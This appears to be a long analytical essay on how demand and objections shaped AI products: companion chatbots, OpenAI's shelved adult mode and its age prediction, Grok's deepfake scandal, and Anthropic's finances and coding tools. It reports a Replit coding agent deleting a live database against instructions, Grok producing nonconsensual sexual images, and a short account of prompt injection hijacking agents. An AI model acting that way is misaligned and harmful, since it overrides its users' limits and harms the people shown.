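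Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) said the company had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game platform. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores payment processors and adult content* (2025) read this as "it's not us". Even if the statement is true, Mastercard may still bear some responsibility. Stores deal with processors and banks, which face penalties for breaking the network's standards, including "the Illegal or Brand-damaging Transactions Rule". The rule's name suggests that a lawful sale can break it, so a cautious processor could demand removals without any instruction from Mastercard.

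In the games case, card-network pressure reached general stores but still targeted sexual content. Among Mastercard's other registered trades, gambling sites must show licences and online pharmacies must show that their sales are legal, but the 2025 rulebook does not require either to obtain written consent or review uploads. Facebook and YouTube do not check the identity of everyone who appears in a video.

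One of the card networks' rules for adult sites may be spreading to other sellers. LegitScript's *Navigating Changes to Mastercard's Merchant Monitoring Program* (2025) describes new requirements in Mastercard's general monitoring of sellers, including a scan of a website before its first transaction and checks on members-only areas. LegitScript sells such checks, so it has reason to stress them. The members-only checks resemble the inspection clause for adult sites, though they are also an obvious way to catch sellers who hide what they sell.

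Some of the card networks' demands have become legally binding on Aylo. Its 2025 settlement with the FTC and the state of Utah requires it to verify that everyone in its videos is an adult who consented, and to remove older videos until it has done so. It must also review users' uploads before publishing them and act on anyone's reports of abuse material, not only those from the people shown. Aylo agreed to pay Utah $5 million.

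The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, applies much more widely than Mastercard's rules. Since May 2026 it has required online platforms to remove sexual images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent and asks for their removal. Mastercard gives adult sites seven business days. Both rules address nonconsensual images, but Congress was also responding to images on ordinary social media and to AI-generated ones, and it would probably have passed a similar law without Mastercard's example.

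## Erotic and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots use a language model, the kind of AI system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, to do what Minitel's paid chat hosts did. Customers talk to a character, such as a friend, a lover or someone from fiction. Some of the talk is sexual but much of it is not, so figures for the whole business overstate the size of its erotic part, as they did for Minitel chat.

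### Many users, little revenue

By July 2025 people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times from Apple's and Google's stores, according to the research firm Appfigures. The best known were Replika, Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* puts total customer spending on the apps by then at $221 million. Appetizer Mobile (2025) reports that $82 million of this came in the first half of 2025 and that Appfigures expected more than $120 million for the year. That forecast looks cautious, because the business had grown by 64 per cent in a year and would need only $38 million in the second half to reach $120 million. If the second half matched the first, the total would be $164 million.

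Revenue from companion apps kept rising, growing by about 30 per cent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from another research firm, Sensor Tower, cited by DigitalToday. No other kind of generative AI app grew as fast. PolyBuzz and Chai earned the most, followed by Zeta, a Korean app that now gets more downloads from Japan than from Korea.

The top tenth of companion apps receive 89 per cent of the revenue. Indicator counts almost 500 such apps, so the other 450 or so would have averaged $30,000 to $40,000 each in 2025. By comparison, the average adult website took in about $36,000 in 1997.

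Estimates of users are rougher. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) cites research by Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University, who found about 29 million active users of chatbots built for romantic or sexual bonding. Her figure leaves out Character.AI and people who use general chatbots the same way. Dividing the apps' revenue by her count gives $4 to $6 a person a year, so most users evidently pay nothing. Alex Cardinell, founder of the companion service Nomi.ai, declined to guess how much of its use is erotic, saying that his company does not monitor conversations for it. There seem to be no public figures for xAI, Elon Musk's company, whose chatbot Grok offers paying subscribers an animated character that flirts with them.

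The companion apps earned about 1 per cent as much as OpenAI, which took in roughly $13 billion in 2025.

| Medium | Adult or companion share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded videotapes, United States, 1979 | 60% | Tapes sold |
| Recorded telephone messages, New York, 1983 | 37.6% | Calls |
| Minitel, 1987 | Between a third and a half | Time spent by consumers |
| Online sales, 1998 | 8% | Money |
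| Companion apps, 2025 | About 1% | Their revenue as a proportion of OpenAI's |

The last row leaves out sales through websites, where the most explicit services probably make most of their sales, since Apple does not allow pornography in its store. Even if the true total were five times as high, it would be only about 6 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and a smaller share of the whole AI industry's.

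Sexual demand may have mattered more at the start. O'Brien reports that sexual content was one of the main attractions almost as soon as the boom in AI images and text began in 2022, and that the image generator Stable Diffusion owed part of its early popularity to customised pornography. But many of those users ran a free model on their own computers, which brought its developers attention but little money.

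### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI largely banned sexual content from ChatGPT for three years. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited a "sexbot avatar" as a product that would raise revenue but that the company had declined to build. On 14 October he announced on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" in December, as Butts reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon allow 'erotica' for adults in major policy shift*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman gave his staff no warning and suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

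Opinions differed on how much revenue erotica would bring OpenAI. Qian thought it would bring "quick money" because the company's subscriptions earned little. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January 2026. If the feature had persuaded 1% of them to start paying $20 a month, it would have brought in about $1.9 billion a year. If those 8 million people had spent only as much as the average companion app user, it would have brought in less than $50 million. The companion market suggests that the investors were closer to the truth, though ChatGPT had a more capable model and many customers who had already trusted it with their card details.

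In December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed it again without setting a date. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson said that other work, such as making the model more intelligent and improving its personality, was "a higher priority for more users right now". On 26 March OpenAI confirmed a Financial Times report that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely, because it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment first.

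In January OpenAI's council of advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the feature. They expected users to become emotionally dependent and minors to gain access. One of them said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", because some users had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. OpenAI told the council it would go ahead anyway. Some employees thought the feature conflicted with the company's mission, and Business Today (2026) quotes a former senior employee who left partly because of it. TechSpot reports that Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had argued against the feature, later lost her job. OpenAI says it dismissed her over an unrelated allegation, which she denies.

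The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That fits OpenAI's other decisions that week, when it closed Sora, its video generator, and gave up a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Sora was not an erotic product, but it used a lot of computing power for little revenue while OpenAI was concentrating on business customers. An adult mode with a small expected return would have been at risk that month even if nobody had found it distasteful, although the advisers' warnings and the lawsuits over users' deaths made it much easier to drop.

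OpenAI has not revived the plan. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian article from September, found that the plan still had no date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI did build the other half of the plan, a way to separate adults from minors, and began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the system uses, including how long an account has existed, the times of day it is active, how its use changes over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person talks about. When the system classifies an account as probably belonging to someone under eighteen, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, gore, dangerous challenges, and content that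 promotes extreme diets or body shaming. OpenAI applies the same restrictions when it is unsure of the user's age.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can appeal to Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie or a photo of a government ID, and in Italy it may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

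Telephone sex lines had to check every caller's age first, while ChatGPT admits everyone and asks for proof of age only from adults it has wrongly classed as minors. Most people therefore never show a document, but the system has to analyse everyone's behaviour and will mistake some minors for adults.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the system at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Financial Times gave an error rate of about 10 per cent, which may be the same figure rounded. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

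Nobody seems to have published how often the system makes the opposite mistake, taking an adult for a minor. That rate matters a great deal because adults far outnumber minors. The table assumes 800 million weekly users (Reuters, via LexisNexis), about 100 million of them minors (Wall Street Journal).

| | If the system misjudges 1% of adults | If it misjudges 10% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Minors it takes for adults (12%) | 12 million | 12 million |
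| Minors it correctly restricts | 88 million | 88 million |
| Adults it restricts by mistake | 7 million | 70 million |
| Adults as a share of everyone restricted | 7% | 44% |

OpenAI can mistake fewer minors for adults by restricting more of the doubtful accounts, but then more adults have to choose between taking a selfie and using a version of ChatGPT meant for teenagers. An adult mode would have made both mistakes worse, because twelve million minors could have reached erotica and adults would have had a new reason to complain about being shut out.

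### Why OpenAI built it

Teenage safety and lawsuits seem to have been the main reasons for OpenAI's age-prediction system. OpenAI announced the system in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) on 16 September 2025, four weeks before Altman's post about erotica. A few weeks before the announcement, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him many times. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) attributes the age system to legal action by such families. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was facing seven lawsuits over psychological harm, according to Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026).

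But from the start, OpenAI meant the system to loosen the rules for adults as well as tighten them for teenagers. On the day of the announcement, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask, but never with teenagers. The company promised adults a way to prove their age and "unlock adult capabilities". A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), linked the January rollout to the coming adult content.

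OpenAI's actions after March 2026 are more informative than either set of statements. It extended its age-prediction system after shelving the erotica feature, which it would have had little reason to do if it had built the system mainly to sell erotica. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, where the system automatically places anyone it estimates to be under eighteen. This version must not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI also uses the age estimate to keep advertisements away from minors.

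OpenAI would probably have built much the same system at about the same time without the erotica plan. The plan may have added some urgency before the December date. It also gave the company a reason to offer adults a convenient way to appeal, although the system's mistakes would have required one anyway. The system had a stronger effect on the plan, because the system's errors became one of the main arguments for dropping adult mode.

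### Grok's image settings

xAI chose to allow more. Grok had a "Spicy" setting for sexual images and video, and the chatbot was part of X, so users could publish what it made at once. In late 2025 and early 2026 they found that Grok would undress people in ordinary photographs on request. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people shown.

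*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. This is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, so it is not a firm minimum, but even a quarter of that would be a very large number. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, or about 30 to 40 million per team member.

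X at first blamed users, and its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In January X limited image requests to Grok on the network to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Charging gave X a payment record for anyone who misused the tool, but it also meant that the people still able to make such images were paying for it. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that still found such images on Grok's platform.

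Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January. It can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October. The European Commission also had an investigation open in December under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

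Some of those affected have gone to court. In July, Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, the court will have imposed a technical requirement on an AI product because of how people used it.

The episode has probably affected companies other than xAI. TechSpot links the pressure on xAI to OpenAI investors' worries about adult mode. The link is plausible because the investors were weighing a similar product two months later. The episode also fits what Tim Dorcey noticed about the early video program CU-SeeMe, where sexual users put other people off. With Grok, though, the people harmed were often not users of the product, and they could not avoid the harm by logging off.

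### The Take It Down Act and Civitai

The American law closest to the Grok case is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made by AI. The ban took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for the 48-hour removal rule. When Grok's images spread in January 2026, prosecutors could charge the people who posted them, but X did not yet have to follow the removal rule.

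The act also deals with images only after someone has published them. A woman has to find the picture, report it and wait, while the tool that made it can keep making more. Since December 2026 the European Union has banned AI "nudification" tools themselves. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will help much if regulators don't enforce existing rules, and the Grok investigation, which was still open when the ban took effect, supports her view. Britain has targeted distribution. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people).

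The Take It Down Act had an earlier effect on Civitai, an Idaho company that runs a website for AI-generated art. Its co-founder, Justin Maier, told O'Brien that the company deliberately allowed mature content because so many people wanted it. Civitai was backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in OpenAI. In 2024 Civitai introduced measures to detect and remove sexual images of children, but users could still find fake pornography of celebrities on the site. In 2025, under pressure from card processors and the new law, it blocked users from making deepfakes of real people, and engagement dropped.

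The payment processors probably had more to do with the timing. Civitai would not face the 48-hour rule until May 2026, while a processor could stop its card payments within weeks. The law may still have influenced the processors, which had less reason to accept the risk once publishing such images was a federal crime. Mastercard's 2021 rules also required consent from everyone shown. A deepfake involves no shoot at which the person shown could be asked for consent, so a blanket ban on images of real people was the simplest way to comply.

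Civitai lost some users as a result, which suggests that many of them had come for images of real people, or that the ban put off others. Payment pressure works on such a company because it sells to the public by card. It would have much less effect on someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California, where many AI companies are based, has gone furthest in regulating companion chatbots, though less far than some legislators wanted. Assembly Bill 1064 would have barred companies from offering anyone under eighteen a chatbot that would foreseeably have sexually explicit exchanges with children or encourage them to harm themselves. The technology industry lobbied heavily against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad on 13 October 2025, and Altman announced ChatGPT's erotica the next day. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote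 the bill, accused OpenAI of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety in a statement from her office, *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human when a user might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. A company that estimates every user's age will find it harder to argue that it did not know a user was a minor, so the law could discourage some companies from estimating age at all.

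U.S. senators from both parties have sponsored the GUARD Act, which would require age verification, ban minors from companion chatbots and make it a crime to knowingly provide children with chatbots that can produce sexual content. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and minors in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

These laws address more than sex. One lawsuit against Character.AI alleged that a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones* formed a sexually abusive relationship with a fourteen-year-old boy and pushed him to kill himself. The case against OpenAI over Adam Raine's death concerned suicide, not erotica. Legislators would therefore probably have written rules on suicide and emotional dependence even if nobody had sold a romantic chatbot. Erotic use had more influence on the requirements to verify age and block sexual content, but those requirements also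 build on existing state laws on pornographic websites.

### What demand has paid for and what objections have produced

So far, objections to these chatbots have led to more new tools than customer demand has. Companion apps collect money mainly through Apple's and Google's existing billing systems, much as Minitel chat services used Kiosque, so they have not had to invent a way to charge. There is no sign that their revenue paid for the large models that others use. Their combined revenue of $164 million a year could not have covered much of a frontier laboratory's research.

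The best evidence for a contribution comes from Maier, who said that training image models on mature material made them better at drawing human anatomy. This is plausible because a model trained on few images of bodies will draw them badly, and any improvement would also help with ordinary pictures of people. But Maier had a commercial reason for saying so, and artists' life drawings or medical images might have produced the same improvement. The gain is a small addition to what image generators can do, and much less than pornography is popularly credited with contributing to video and payments.

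OpenAI's attempt might have added something more useful if it had succeeded. Refusing all sexual requests is fairly easy, but allowing some of them requires a model that can tell a lawful story from an unlawful one. When OpenAI's engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. A company selling erotica would have had to solve that problem, and the solution might have helped with other subjects where acceptable and unacceptable content look alike. OpenAI gave up its commercial reason to work on the problem when it shelved the feature.

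Objections have led to age prediction, ChatGPT for Teens and a good deal of business for outside companies such as Persona. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes the age-assurance sector as booming. Persona's customer here is a chatbot company that doesn't offer pornography, whereas Adult Check served people who wanted to see it. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for other developers, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Like PhotoDNA, the tool came from a general technology company under public pressure rather than a seller of erotica.

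Tools made in response to objections don't always work well, partly because a company can answer its critics just by launching a tool. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and found that it failed in five key areas. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that safeguards OpenAI had promised were not working as described. The group campaigns for stricter protection and presumably went looking for failures, but the age estimate is of limited use if the version for teenagers doesn't protect them.

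## Coding tools and business customers of AI companies

Companion apps earned about 1 per cent as much as OpenAI did in 2025. Programmers and the businesses that employ them have paid AI companies far more. The fullest evidence about these customers is the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed on 26 October 2026. An American company has to publish this document, with its accounts and a list of risks, before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's sale in November raised $81 billion, more than any earlier public share sale, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

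### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic had sales of $41 million in 2023, its first commercial year, and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Sales were $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Third-quarter sales were $17.0 billion, according to an amended filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and none of the sales in these periods came from advertising.

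Anthropic earned 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by usage and 21 per cent from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The company measures usage in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

Metered prices bring in the most money from coding agents, programs that carry out a programming task in many steps with little supervision. An agent rereads the customer's files and its own earlier work at each step, so it uses a lot of tokens. An agent that read 5 million tokens and wrote 200,000 in a working day would cost $24 on Opus 5.5 before discounts, or about $500 a month. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person on Claude's Enterprise plan who doesn't write code, according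 to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

Most of the money comes from a small number of large accounts.

| Customers, year to September 2026 | Number | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at least $100,000 | more than 11,900 | $26.1 billion | about $2.2 million |
| Spending less | about 40 million | about $9.2 billion | about $230 |

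The five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. Their share was 21 per cent in the third quarter, so it must have been nearly 30 per cent in the first half.

Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue is harder to estimate, because the published figures are split by how customers pay, not by what they use Claude for. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's total annual rate that month at $14 billion, which would make Claude Code's share about 18 per cent. The share for all coding must be higher, since other companies also pay Anthropic by the token to run their coding tools on Claude.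 PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note from June, estimated that Anthropic had 54 per cent of the business market for AI coding and that businesses provided about 80 per cent of its revenue. About half seems a fair guess for coding's share, though the evidence is also consistent with a much higher or lower figure.

### Annualised revenue

OpenAI is still private and discloses much less. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below what it had hoped for. They blamed customers who had not increased their spending and the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the slowdown to the model. OpenAI replied that its advertising business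 was growing quickly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. If it sold $5 billion of metered use in 28 days and $1 billion of subscriptions in a month, its annualised revenue would be $77 billion ($65 billion plus $12 billion). A 20 per cent drop in metered use over the next 28 days would reduce that total by $13 billion.

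Customers have not promised to pay these sums. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, but at the end of September its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future sales. OpenAI calculates its figure in a similar way, adding its subscription income to a yearly projection of recent use.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through partners differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). Futurum Group says Anthropic records such sales in full, while OpenAI records only its own share. If a customer spent $100 and the partner kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI would record $80 of revenue.

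Counting partners' sales in full greatly increases OpenAI's reported revenue. In September many outlets reported that its annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) later explained that this figure included an adjustment to count partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The quarterly figure for OpenAI in the table comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

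| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, multiplied by four | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Annualised revenue, each company's own method | $80 billion (October, Sacra's estimate) | $50 billion (November) |
| Annualised revenue, partners' sales counted in full | $80 billion (October, Sacra's estimate) | about $70 billion (September) |

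Annualised revenue is more than four times the quarter's sales for both companies because both were growing during the quarter. Anthropic seems to be ahead on any measure, but its lead is much smaller when both companies count revenue the same way.

### What the models are good at

Customers could shape AI by paying for the computing used to develop new models. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered 58 per cent of its spending on computing and infrastructure, and investors supplied the rest. In the same months of 2026, revenue was 1.8 times that spending. Sales on this scale probably improved models sooner than investors' money alone would have.

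Whether customers decide which skills improve first is a separate question. If they do, models should be strongest at the work that brings in the most money. Four tests provide rough evidence on this.

| Test | What it measures | Earlier best score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a project's maintainer would accept the AI's changes to the code | none (new in October 2026) | 49.1% |
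| Remote Labor Index | Whether paid freelance projects come out at least as well as a professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Questions that people find easy | none (new in November 2026) | 96% to 98% on one try; 86% when answers must be consistent |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the scores for the Remote Labor Index and for FrontierCode, which the coding company Cognition runs. Fable 5.2 scored highest on both in Anthropic's comparison. On the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 each scored about 21 per cent. The 2.5 per cent figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), which introduced the index.

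GPT-6 Astra achieved the mathematics score, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

The tests differ in difficulty, so a score of 49 on one and 97 on another doesn't show that models are worse at programming than at mathematics. The speed of improvement is more informative. Models went from failing almost all of the FrontierMath problems to solving almost all of them in about fourteen months, though hardly anyone pays for research mathematics. OpenAI's annualised revenue was no higher two months after GPT-6 Astra reached that score. A company guided by what its customers paid for would have had little reason to put mathematics first.

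### Why code and mathematics improved together

One explanation is that software can check code and mathematics automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The program can run tests on code, compare a mathematical answer with a known one, or use a proof checker. It can do this millions of times at low cost, whereas a legal brief or a marketing plan needs a person or another model to judge it.

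The same difference appears within programming. An older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, scored a model's changes by running tests, and models did so well on it that OpenAI stopped reporting results in 2026. Models do much worse on FrontierCode, which measures whether a maintainer would accept the change. That also depends on whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project. The comparison is imperfect because some models had seen SWE-bench problems in training, and Cognition presumably designed FrontierCode to be difficult.

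Visual perception doesn't fit this explanation so well, because a question about a picture can have one correct answer that a program checks as easily as a sum. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google attribute 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. They also found that extra reasoning helped far less with questions about pictures than with text. The methods that made models better at mathematics and code did so largely by improving their reasoning, which may be why they have done less for vision.

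Weak demand could also explain the gap. Programmers mostly work with text, while office agents, which have to read screens, are a newer business. Anthropic released its own, Claude Cowork, only in January 2026. Enterprise users who don't code spend little, which suggests that this market is still small. But the gap is also narrow. A model that gets 97 per cent of the exam's 544 questions right misses about 16, and the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

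### Coding for the companies' own research

AI companies also want good programming models for themselves, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

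In its amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" its definition of dramatic progress due to AI. On 10 November it announced that it had met the definition, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR, an independent evaluator with access to company data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

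Anthropic would therefore probably have trained its models to program even if nobody outside had wanted to buy them. Mowshowitz's reading has a weakness as evidence, because a company selling shares has a reason to present its most profitable product as the key to its future. METR doesn't have that incentive, and its estimate is consistent with the same explanation.

Both explanations could be true, and mathematics doesn't settle which matters more. Progress there shows that models can improve very quickly without paying customers when answers are easy to check, but people buying other products paid for some of the computing. Mathematics may also help with research, and a famous result is good publicity.

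Customers have had a clearer effect on price. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organisations cut back because metered use cost too much, and predicted that Anthropic would make Claude Code cheaper to run before making it more capable. Anthropic has since told investors that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. According to Sacra, the company estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Willison noted that Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 is also more capable, so Forrester was wrong to expect a trade-off between cost and capability.

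### Safety features and who asked for them

Coding agents work on a customer's own computers, where a mistake can delete files or publish secrets. From its first release in February 2025, Claude Code asked the user's permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic anticipated such accidents and added these prompts before the tool had any outside customers.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the agent and had told it not to change anything. Replit responded within days by starting to separate its customers' test databases from their live ones.

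Permission prompts slow people down, and someone who sees dozens a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's engineers called this "approval fatigue" in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. A sandbox limits the files an agent can change and the websites it can contact, and lets it work within those limits without asking. It needs both limits, because an agent with free access to the internet could send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file could loosen its own limits on internet access. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. Users wanted fewer interruptions, and the sandbox was probably safer than prompts that nobody read.

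Regulators required audit logs, which record who used a system and what they did, before AI companies offered them. Since 2005, American rules have required hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patients' data. Brokers also have to keep their business messages. Hospitals and brokers could not easily buy a chatbot without similar records. When Anthropic launched its Enterprise plan in September 2024, it listed audit logs among the features. PitchBook says customers would find it hard to switch from Claude Code to a rival partly because it is part of their compliance systems.

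Businesses pushed AI companies to change how they handle data. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models on data that business customers sent through its programming interface, unless they opted in, and set a default 30-day limit on keeping it. OpenAI said it was responding to customer feedback. Ordinary ChatGPT users could keep their conversations out of training only from late April, after Italy's data protection authority had blocked the service.

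Business customers' wishes can conflict with safety. A bank, for example, may want an AI company to delete its conversations immediately, but the company can look for patterns of misuse only in conversations it keeps. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Fable, which Anthropic discusses in its filing, among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

Researchers were the first to raise the problem of instructions hidden in documents. An agent that reads a web page or an email can treat text in it as an instruction from its user. Willison named this attack prompt injection in September 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) showed that instructions hidden on a web page could take control of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. No known victim or regulator had yet asked for a defence.

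Customers have since had good reason to ask for one, because the stolen data would be theirs. When Anthropic tested an agent for web browsers in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. Anthropic first offered the agent to only 1,000 subscribers. The example is more than a year old, but it shows a company limiting the release of a product people wanted because its defences were not good enough.

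### One model sold as two products

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has different safeguards. Sacra describes the same arrangement for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

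The split helps because a thief and an engineer who has to fix a flaw can ask the same question about how to break into a program. A filter based only on the question has to answer both or refuse both. If the company checks who its customers are beforehand, it can help the engineer and refuse the thief.

This resembles the 1987 system in which telephone sex lines mailed customers access codes after checking their written applications. OpenAI's shelved adult mode would also have screened customers, by age. Such checks exclude some people with a good reason for access. An independent security researcher may find it harder to get approval than a large company, much as small adult sites found it harder to afford compliance with the card networks' rules.

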